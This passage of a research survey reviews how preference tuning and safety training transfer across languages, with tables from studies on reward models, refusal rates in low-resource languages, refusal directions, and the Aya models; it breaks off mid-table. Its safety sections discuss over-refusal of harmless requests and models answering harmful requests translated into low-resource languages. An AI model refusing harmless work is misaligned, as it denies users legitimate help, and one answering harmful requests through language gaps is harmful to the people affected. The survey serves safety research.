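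For mathematics, the claim rests on the best averages excluding English, which were 37.4% with Spanish and French and 36.6% with Japanese and Chinese. This 0.8-point difference is no basis for choosing a script, because the two series already differed by 3.1 points at the start (21.9% and 25.0%), when both used only English examples. The drop in Korean also lowered the last result for the Japanese and Chinese mix.

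### How a judge can score a language it was not trained on

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If the network turns a prompt and answer into a vector $h$, the score is $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a vector of weights set during training on preferences. Now suppose that a Turkish translation of an answer gives the English vector plus a shift $b$, the same for all Turkish text, and an error $e$ particular to that answer. The difference between the scores of two Turkish answers is then

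$$w\cdot(h_w + b + e_w) - w\cdot(h_l + b + e_l) = w\cdot(h_w - h_l) + w\cdot(e_w - e_l)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the English vectors of the better and worse answers. Like the language offsets in the scores that Zhou and colleagues measured, the shift cancels, so the judge ranks the two Turkish answers as it would the English ones unless the errors outweigh the English margin. If the network knows little Turkish, the errors will be large and good English preference data won't help.

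In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of reward model language and target language among German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, for summarisation, and trained each reward model on roughly 8,000 to 14,000 human ratings of summaries in one language. The model that wrote the summaries had already been instruction-tuned in the target language, so only the preference data could come from another language.

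They used the scores in two ways. One was best-of-n, in which the model writes several summaries and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the resulting summary to one from the instruction-tuned model.

| Method and language of the summaries | Judge trained on the same language | Average of the five other judges |
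|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, English | 60.9 | 57.9 |
| Best-of-n, Spanish | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, English | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, Spanish | 62.7 | 64.1 |

All 20 combinations with a judge from another language beat the instruction-tuned model more than 50% of the time, although Russian and Vietnamese judges barely improved English summaries under best-of-n. People made 250 comparisons for each reinforcement learning result, which gives an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, and 100 for each best-of-n result, which gives about 10. The small lead of the foreign judges under reinforcement learning is therefore not meaningful, but the gains over the instruction-tuned model are mostly too consistent to be chance.

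Wu and colleagues suggest why a reward model trained in another language might sometimes do better. A Spanish reward model may have learned to give higher scores to particular Spanish words, and a model writing in Spanish can learn to use them. A German reward model would reward German words, which the Spanish-writing model rarely uses. As evidence, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a very small difference.

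Using the judge directly also worked slightly better than translating its training data into the target language and training a new judge on it. Over the 30 pairs of different languages, the average win rate under best-of-n was 58.8% with direct transfer and 57.5% with translation, according to a large PaLM 2 model. Neither similarity between languages nor the amount of pretraining text predicted which judges would transfer well, but English was usually a good source language.

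Results for dialogue were less clear. With a smaller PaLM 2 model and preferences in English, Spanish and Russian, using a Spanish judge improved English answers in 71.4% of human comparisons, compared with 67.6% for an English judge. Using an English judge improved Spanish answers in only 52.0% of comparisons.

### English preferences or translated ones?

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, make a stronger claim for English. They collected about 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. They measured how often each model picked the better of two answers in a translated benchmark. Each cell of the table gives the result for the reward model trained on translations into the test language, followed by the result for the one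 trained on English.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 81.0 / 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 75.8 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 68.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 69.6 / 70.7 |

English training was clearly better for the 3-billion-parameter models, but at 7 billion parameters its lead shrank to about a point, and in Spanish it reversed. Much of the lead at the smaller size came from reasoning questions, which include programming. On these questions, the English-trained Llama scored 79.3% in Chinese, while the Chinese-trained one scored 52.6%.

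Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to how training changes the network. They passed the same text in five languages through each reward model and measured how similar the resulting vectors were. Training on English kept the vectors closest to those of the original model, while training on Korean made them most alike across languages. They argue that a reward model needs to preserve what the base model learned about each language.

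A simpler explanation is that the English data was the original and the rest was machine translation. A poor translation can make a programming question less useful for training, and it might also cause larger changes to the network. But translation may not be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues used human ratings collected in each language and English still did well. When PaLM 2 and GPT-4 judged best-of-n summaries, those chosen by the English reward model had a higher win rate than those chosen by the same-language model in all five other languages. With reinforcement learning, GPT-4 found little difference. The English reward model also had about 14,000 ratings to train on, while the others had fewer than 9,000 each. A fair test of English as a source would need preference data of equal quality and quantity in both languages.

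Even the English-trained judges were less accurate outside English. The Llama judge scored 90.0% on the English benchmark, 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese, although errors in the translated questions may account for some of the gap.

The judges were still good enough to use for training. Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With the English-trained judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by up to 9.3 percentage points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English-trained judge did better than a judge trained in the target language in three languages and tied with it in Chinese. GPT-4o, rather than human readers of these languages, compared the answers.

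### Seven languages and one English-trained judge

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, use a newer judge of this kind, Skywork-Reward-V2, which is based on the multilingual Qwen3-8B but learned its preferences from English data only. It picks the better answer 88.2% of the time on M-RewardBench. Their method, CroCo, works as follows:

1. A translation model turns 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
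2. The model being tuned writes 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and the judge scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the second-worst of the 64.
4. DPO with LoRA trains the model on these pairs, either in one language or in all seven together.

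They tried it on EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. The table shows how much tuning changed each model's average score on EuroEval, which tests reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar.

| Language | EuroLLM, one language | EuroLLM, seven languages | EuroLLM, seven languages, Tiny Aya's answers | Tiny Aya, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
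| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| English | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| German | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Training EuroLLM on its own answers improved 10 of its 14 results, though most of the gains were small. Scores for Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Tiny Aya hardly changed, with no result moving by more than 0.6 points. The paper's text reports gains in 11 of Tiny Aya's 14 results, but the published scores show only seven.

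Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on using the model's own answers, because EuroLLM gained less from Tiny Aya's answers than from its own. But the averages differ by only 0.2 points, and EuroLLM did better in Danish with Tiny Aya's answers. Tiny Aya is also the weaker model, so the quality of the answers could matter as much as which model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues did not try training Tiny Aya on EuroLLM's answers, which would have helped separate the two effects.

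DPO on English prompts and answers alone raised EuroLLM's average over the six other languages by about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.9 for DPO on each target language. Without Italian, which has only three test sets, the gain was larger with English pairs (0.6 points) than with target-language pairs (0.3). This is direct but modest evidence that preference tuning in English improves performance in other languages.

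Instruction tuning on the translated data hurt performance far more than DPO did. For EuroLLM, tuning on English alone lowered the English score by 0.1 points, while tuning on all seven languages lowered it by 3.9. The English examples were the same in both runs, so the other languages or the longer training must have caused the larger drop. The gap with DPO may be partly due to the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for instruction tuning.

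Open-ended answers improved more than the EuroEval scores. Zhang and colleagues used two models to judge answers from before and after joint DPO on 498 prompts per language, counting ties as half a win. With Qwen3.6-35B as judge, win rates across the seven languages were 53.8% to 58.4% for EuroLLM and 55.5% to 66.3% for Tiny Aya. With Magistral Small as judge, Tiny Aya's win rate was 54.9% in Spanish but only 49.3% in Danish and 47.4% in English. Qwen3.6 is more accurate than Magistral on M-RewardBench (90.8% against 78.9%), but it comes from the same family as the reward model's base and may favor the same kinds of answers.

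In a small test in Danish, scoring new answers during training brought almost no gain, while training on fixed pairs raised the score by about 0.6. Dang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared RLOO with DPO. The Danish test used a different online method with only 16 answers per prompt, so it is weak evidence about online training in general.

### Right language, good answer, local taste

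All of this transfer depends on a base model that already handles the target language. For instruction tuning, the clearest evidence is the Arabic mathematics results. For reward models, this is mostly an inference, because Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues trained theirs only on multilingual base models and tested mainly languages with plenty of text. Zhang and colleagues tuned EuroLLM separately on four languages with less text, Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. It improved on open-ended prompts in all four, but every language they tested uses the Latin script.

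A higher "helpfulness" score can also reflect different skills, the simplest of which is answering in the user's language. After English-only tuning, Llama 3.1 had an average rating of 1.44 in Arabic. If its Arabic answers deserved a 4 and all its other answers were in the wrong language, only about 15% of its answers were in Arabic. The rise in Llama's ratings may therefore come largely from answering in the right language more often.

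A model can learn or lose this habit from preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on all seven languages, using pairs whose two answers could be in different languages. Scores mostly rose when the prompt was in the language of the preferred answer. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, scores fell by 4.7 points in French and 2.0 in Spanish but rose by 7.3 in Italian.

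Most of the evidence for transfer concerns instruction following, which is a broader skill. A complete answer to the coffee question is complete in any language, so a judge can learn to recognise completeness from English examples. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that a good English answer remains good when translated into Spanish. They expect transfer to be weaker for tasks that depend on culture, but did not test this.

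Suppose a Korean user asks for a message declining a dinner invitation from a senior colleague. A judge trained on English might give a high score to a short, friendly refusal that a Korean reader would find rude. Training the model on that judge's scores would make it worse at this task, but its measured helpfulness could still rise because translated test prompts include few such cases.

On ordinary chat in Chinese, Hong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge was right only 55.0% of the time when trained on English preferences and 67.9% when trained on Chinese ones. This gap doesn't show that local preferences fail to transfer, because the Chinese preferences were translated from the English ones and so contained no Chinese taste to learn. A judge trained on Spanish translations did even better, at 71.5%. Finding out whether local preferences transfer would take judgements by Korean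 or Chinese speakers on questions from their own daily lives.

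## Does safety training carry over to other languages?

Much of what a model learns about helpfulness in English carries over to languages it already knows well. Safety is harder to transfer because the model has to refuse some requests, such as help with a crime, and answer others, such as how to get coffee out of a shirt. It can go wrong by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). In a language it understands poorly, it may also misunderstand the request and give an irrelevant reply, which is harmless but isn't evidence of safety.

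### Two results from 2024

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used DPO on English text alone to make models less likely to continue a passage with toxic language, and found that the effect transferred strongly to other languages. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Other multilingual models also improved.

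Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, came to a much gloomier conclusion about harmful requests. They translated a set of these from English into 18 languages and gave them to GPT-4. After translating the answers back, they had GPT-4 label each one as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant, and calculated two rates:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

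The harmful rate averaged less than 1% in nine high-resource languages and 30% in nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Maori and Urdu. The following rate averaged almost 100% in the high-resource languages and 74% in the low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues tested whether tuning could close this gap. They translated English safety data into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They then instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B on all ten languages, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on translated preferences. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own tuned version. The table gives average percentages. The "harmful, of all" columns are approximate because they are the product of the two average rates.

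| Model | High-resource: harmful rate | following rate | harmful, of all | Low-resource: harmful rate | following rate | harmful, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before tuning | 77.4 | 33.0 | 26 | 80.4 | 24.8 | 20 |
| Instruction tuning | 57.4 | 37.8 | 22 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 33.8 | 22 | 78.0 | 23.6 | 18 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 90.8 | 32 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 21 |

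Instruction tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and by 9.8 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning gave worse results than instruction tuning alone. When Shen and colleagues tuned on a single low-resource language, they saw no benefit in either group of languages.

How safe a model looks in low-resource languages depends heavily on the measure. Llama 2 Chat gave a smaller share of harmful answers in low-resource languages (21% of all answers) than in high-resource ones (32%), because 63% of its low-resource answers were irrelevant. Counting harmful answers alone would make it look safer in Igbo than in French. The harmful rate avoids this mistake by leaving out irrelevant answers, but it then covers only the requests the model understood, which are a minority in low-resource languages.

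The reward model explains part of the failure. It scored the better answer higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance. M-RewardBench found a less extreme version of this gap among better-resourced languages.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is too little pretraining text in low-resource languages. As evidence, they cite ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. After the same instruction tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. But its rate was also 2.4 points lower in high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. They rule out the tuning data as a cause because every language had the same amount of it. But the quality of that data may have differed, because the 1.3-billion-parameter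 translation model they used probably produced worse Kamba than Spanish.

### Avoiding an insult and refusing a request

The two experiments differ in their languages as well as their results. The toxicity experiment covered only high- and mid-resource languages because its scoring tool, Perspective API, did not support others, so it can't show whether English training would have reduced toxicity in Hausa or Igbo. Shen and colleagues found that tuning on a high-resource language did help in other high-resource languages. Both results would make sense if safety training transfers only to languages the model knows well.

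Whether safety training carries over may also depend on the task. When a model continues a passage with an insult, the insult reflects the model's own tendency to produce toxic text, which training can weaken. The toxicity paper traced this tendency in mGPT to neurons that both respond to toxic text and promote toxic words in several languages. Weakening these neurons with English data should reduce toxicity in the other languages too, even if the model never identifies the user's intent.

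A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand the request well enough to recognise the harm. It might also recognise the harm and answer anyway.

Comprehension is also relevant to toxicity, since detoxification transferred better to languages in which the model was good at matching English sentences with their translations. To separate the effect of the task from that of the language, an experiment would need to use the same model, languages and English safety data for both tasks. If toxic continuations became rarer in Hausa but harmful answers did not, the difference would be due to the task.

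### Recognising harm without acting on it

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for models that recognise harmful prompts but don't refuse them. They tested three instruction-tuned models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

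| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

In seven languages between these two groups, such as Arabic and Hindi, the average was 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they could still refuse selectively. However, when a model didn't refuse a harmful prompt, its answer wasn't necessarily harmful, since some replies may have been nonsense.

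Aziz and colleagues then examined the models' internal vectors. Using only high-resource languages, they found the direction that best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, then scored prompts in other languages along it. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher, and in most languages a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, and fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

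As an invented example, suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 5. In English, harmful prompts score around 7 and harmless ones around 2. In Khmer, they score around 4 and 0. The two kinds of prompt are just as easy to tell apart in Khmer, but the model refuses almost none of them.

This is good evidence that some information about harm survives in low-resource languages, but weaker evidence that the models understand the harm. The harmless prompts in this dataset come from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions differ from the harmful prompts in topic as well as intent. A model could therefore separate the two by recognising a few words about weapons or crime. A harder test would pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

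Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar measurements. They compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, they subtracted the average vector of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. If the result is $r_{\text{en}}$ for English and $r_\ell$ for another language, the share of the English signal that remains is

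$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language shift the model's vectors as far in the English direction as harmful prompts in English do. A negative value means a shift in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for literal translations at layer 16.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
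|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Low values here can be consistent with the finding that harmful prompts are easy to separate. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is a tenth as large as in English, and scores also vary a tenth as much, the two groups overlap no more than they do in English, even though the signal is only 10% as large.

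The negative values are harder to reconcile, because they mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Both teams studied Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 and Llama models, so the disagreement probably comes from the prompts, the layer or the direction they used. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to find their direction, while Oppong and colleagues used only English.

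Oppong and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused, and the internal signal may predict that poorly. Swahili in Llama retained far more of the English signal than any other combination of language and model. Yet in *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.6% of a set of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 19.2% in Korean and 1.5% in English.

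Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the literal translations to sound more natural and fit local culture. This changed the retained signal by at most about 3 percentage points. Local phrasing therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the signal is weak, though it might still affect the models' answers.

Ivanova (2026) reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that a model's internal refusal signals transfer well from languages in which it refuses fairly reliably, but poorly from those in which it rarely refuses.

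### English safety data in newer models

Miao and colleagues also tested whether English safety data is enough. They trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English alone or in English and other languages. Their method updates less than 1% of the parameters, chosen because they belong to chains of neurons that are active when the model refuses. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that each model answered on two sets of translated requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

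| Model and test | Before training | English data only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.2 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 22.8 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

The paper prints the two starting figures for Qwen the other way round. This looks like a mistake, because elsewhere it reports a higher rate for Qwen on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x.

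Training on English data alone cut Gemma's harmful answers by about 69% on both tests. If the starting figures are indeed swapped, it cut Qwen's by 61% on AdvBench-x but had no effect on MultiJail. In that case, whether Qwen's English training carries over to other languages depends on the test, and a study that used only AdvBench-x would have missed the failure to transfer.

Miao and colleagues explain the benefit of adding other languages in terms of gradient conflict. English data makes the model safer in Swahili only if the two languages' gradients align on the parameters that matter for safety in both, whereas Swahili data helps directly. The argument applies to one small training step, and adding languages also adds examples, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the variety of languages.

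Safety training in several languages also made Gemma safer in languages the training left out. Miao and colleagues excluded Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time, and tested the model on the excluded language. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench-x and from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail.

Tuning can reduce harmful answers in lower-resource languages more than it did with Llama 2. Tuning on safety data in several languages cut the share of harmful AdvBench-x requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. On MultiJail, the share fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali. But Llama 3.1 is a newer model that Meta had already trained to refuse, and it is probably better at Swahili than Llama 2 was at Kamba. The 2024 result may therefore still hold for languages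 as poorly covered as Kamba.

### Twelve European languages at two model sizes

The most detailed comparison of language mixtures comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. To see what new training would restore, they started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusal behaviour other developers had disabled. They then used DPO on 2,889 pairs per language, and the preferred answer in every pair was a refusal.

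The high-resource group was English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. These six languages have far more text than Igbo or Twi, and Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, with 1,400 requests per language.

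| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
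| Meta's original tuned model | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough. At 70 billion parameters, the English-only model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while the model trained on all twelve languages answered 1.5% and 0.7%. But most of the effect of English training did carry over, cutting the average for low-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. The twelve-language model was also trained on twelve times as many pairs. A run with about 240 pairs in each language would show whether adding languages helps without extra data.

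At 8 billion parameters, however, the English-only model was safer. Averaged over all languages, it answered 2.5% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for the twelve-language model. The paper says the twelve-language mixture was best at both sizes, but its scores show this only for the larger model.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on each language separately. Every run used the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. The average harmful-answer rate over the twelve languages was 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. After training on Latvian, the model still answered 35% of harmful requests in English. For 7 of the 11 other languages, including Latvian, the model gave fewer harmful answers in that language after training on English than after training on the language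 itself.

Incorrect labels are unlikely to be the reason. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked 1,200 preferred answers across the twelve languages and found that all were valid refusals. But unnatural text or the model's weaker knowledge of Latvian could have made the Latvian pairs less useful.

These results concern restoring refusals that had been disabled. Meta's original training may have left traces in many languages, which a little English data could reactivate. Teaching a model to refuse for the first time may take more data in each language.

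### Refusing in the wrong language

English-only training may also have worked well on the smaller model because it changed the language of the model's answers. Afterwards, the share of answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model may have switched to English, where it had just learned to refuse, without learning to refuse in Slovak at all.

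Switching to English can't explain all of the transfer. Answers to Spanish prompts stayed in Spanish about 99% of the time, yet the share of harmful answers fell from 73.5% to 0.4% after English-only training. The larger model also kept to the user's language almost everywhere. For Slovak, calculating the harmful-answer rate separately for replies in Slovak and in English would show how much the switch contributed.

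It might also explain why adding Slovak data made the smaller model worse in Slovak. Harmful answers in Slovak rose from 3.6% with English-only training to 9.2% with all twelve languages. If the added data led the model to reply in Slovak more often, it could no longer rely on its English refusals. The increase could also be due to interference between languages, or to chance, since there was only one run per mixture.

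A refusal in English still prevents harm. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did best among the existing models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, answering no more than 2% of harmful requests in any of the twelve languages. It almost always replied with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A Latvian speaker in distress who asks about self-harm would be safer with this reply than with instructions. But someone who doesn't read English wouldn't understand it, and even someone who does would get no help from it.

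### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all the tests of harmful requests above. This is a real risk with RefusEU, the dataset by Krasnodębska and colleagues, because every preferred answer in it is a refusal. They checked for side effects with a multiple-choice knowledge test, where scores hardly changed, and with ratings of fluency and correctness on 50 ordinary prompts per language. Neither directly tests over-refusal, which is most likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process.

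Miao and colleagues used a test set called XSTest to measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. After training in several languages, Gemma's refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% and Llama's from 6.4% to 4.0%, but Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, all three refused less than 1% of the time. They describe refusal rates as comparable to those of the original models, which is fair for Gemma and Llama. But Qwen refuses more than three times as many harmless requests on XSTest as it did before, so some of its improvement on harmful ones may come from greater general caution.

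These figures are not broken down by language. XSTest was originally written in English, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in Bengali might refuse far more harmless requests in Bengali than in English. Measuring this would require Bengali requests that sound dangerous but are harmless.

The results from Aziz and colleagues show why it is necessary to measure refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. In low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones, a difference of 34.1 points. If training raised the first figure to 70% and the second to 50%, the models would look much safer if judged only on harmful prompts, but the difference would shrink to 20 points. Most of the extra refusals would be of harmless prompts that the models used to answer.

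In a check of 600 responses, labels from the judge that Aziz and colleagues used matched human labels 92.5% of the time. The judge mislabeled answers as refusals more often than it mislabeled refusals as answers, so both refusal rates are probably a little too high.

### Dangers that refusal tests miss

In August 2026, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found the same gap across many models and tests. They attribute it to uneven pretraining, too few preference judgements by native speakers, poor transfer of internal safety signals and tests that ignore local culture. They don't measure how much each cause contributes, and some of the causes overlap. For instance, uneven pretraining could cause the poor transfer.

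Upadhayay and Behzadan found in 2025 that tuning a safe model on a new language can weaken its safety even when all of the new data is harmless. A developer who adds Hausa to make a model more helpful should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards in both English and Hausa.

Evidence on commercial models is thinner. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The differences are large, but each language had only 14 prompts, so a rate of 50% is uncertain by about 26 points either way.

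The English requests were also worded differently from the others, which could affect refusals regardless of language. Faruna counted refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so a refusal written in Hausa could count as a harmful answer. A fairer comparison would use the same wording in every language and have native speakers judge the replies.

Even an accurate count of refusals would miss some unsafe answers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which gpt-oss-20b, which did so well in the twelve European languages, gave unsafe advice in Hausa and presented toxic local products as safe for people. Someone asking whether a product is safe isn't making a harmful request, so the model shouldn't refuse. A safe answer requires information about the product's toxicity, which safety data translated from English is unlikely to provide.

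## What can developers do to cover many languages without losing quality?

Developers can keep a single model and change only how they train it, for instance by drawing examples from small languages more often, filtering preference pairs by their gradients, or training on the model's own answers. These changes require no extra computation once training ends. Developers can also reduce how much each set of parameters has to cover by dropping languages, training a separate model for each region, or giving each group of languages its own add-on parameters. Cohere has tried both dropping languages and training regional models in its Aya series of open models.

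### From 101 languages to 23, then up to 70

Aya 101 covered 101 languages, but its successor Aya 23, with 8 or 35 billion parameters, covered only 23. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the developers had realised that adding languages in bulk was hurting performance, so they covered fewer languages in more depth. Aya Expanse then added preference tuning and model merging, which averages the parameters of separately tuned models.

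The Aya releases are poor evidence of how the number of languages affects quality, because the models also differ in other ways. *X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Aya 101 builds on mT5, which has separate networks for reading the prompt and writing the answer, while Aya 23 uses a single network for both. Aya Expanse introduced two techniques at once, so a better score would not show which one helped.

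Xu and colleagues also plot several models' average translation quality against the number of languages each supports, and the average falls as the number rises. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they score each model on a different set of languages. Adding Malagasy can lower a model's average even if its German translations are as good as before.

A fairer comparison uses the same languages for every model. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, March 2026), the report on Cohere's 70-language model with 3.35 billion parameters, includes scores for open-ended answers in 66 languages. GPT-4.1 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency, coherence and following instructions. In the table, the "six languages" are the ones SmolLM3 supports: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

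| Model | Languages supported | Average score, six languages | Average score, 66 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 6 | 91.8 | 43.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | about 12 | 92.5 | 61.6 |
| Tiny Aya Global 3.35B | 70 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 119 | 95.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | over 140 | 95.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 201 | 95.6 | 81.1 |

Supporting only six languages gave SmolLM3 no visible advantage in those languages. The three models with the most languages did better, but their broader coverage may not be the reason, because they are slightly larger and were trained differently (Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and SmolLM3 on 11 trillion). Still, if covering many languages unavoidably hurt quality a lot at this size, we would expect to see some sign of it here.

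Tiny Aya compares best with other models in languages that models tend to handle poorly. It solved 39.2% of grade-school mathematics problems in African languages, compared with 17.6% for Gemma 3 4B. In English, however, it solved 72%, compared with Gemma's 92%. On Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, it scored lower than four of the five other models.

A less favourable outside evaluation, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), found that Tiny Aya is strongly skewed towards the highest-resource languages and underperforms on the rest. Some of the languages tested, such as Abkhaz, are not among those Tiny Aya was designed to cover, which may explain part of the skew.

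### How Tiny Aya's developers made and divided the data

Salamanca and colleagues pretrained one model on 6 trillion tokens. For instruction tuning, they sorted the languages into five regions by linguistic ties, geography and available data. They built four mixtures, one for the global model and one for each of the three regional models, Earth, Fire and Water. The table gives the percentages in each mixture.

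| | Global | Earth | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions in focus | All | Europe, West Asia, Africa | South Asia | Europe, West Asia, Asia-Pacific |
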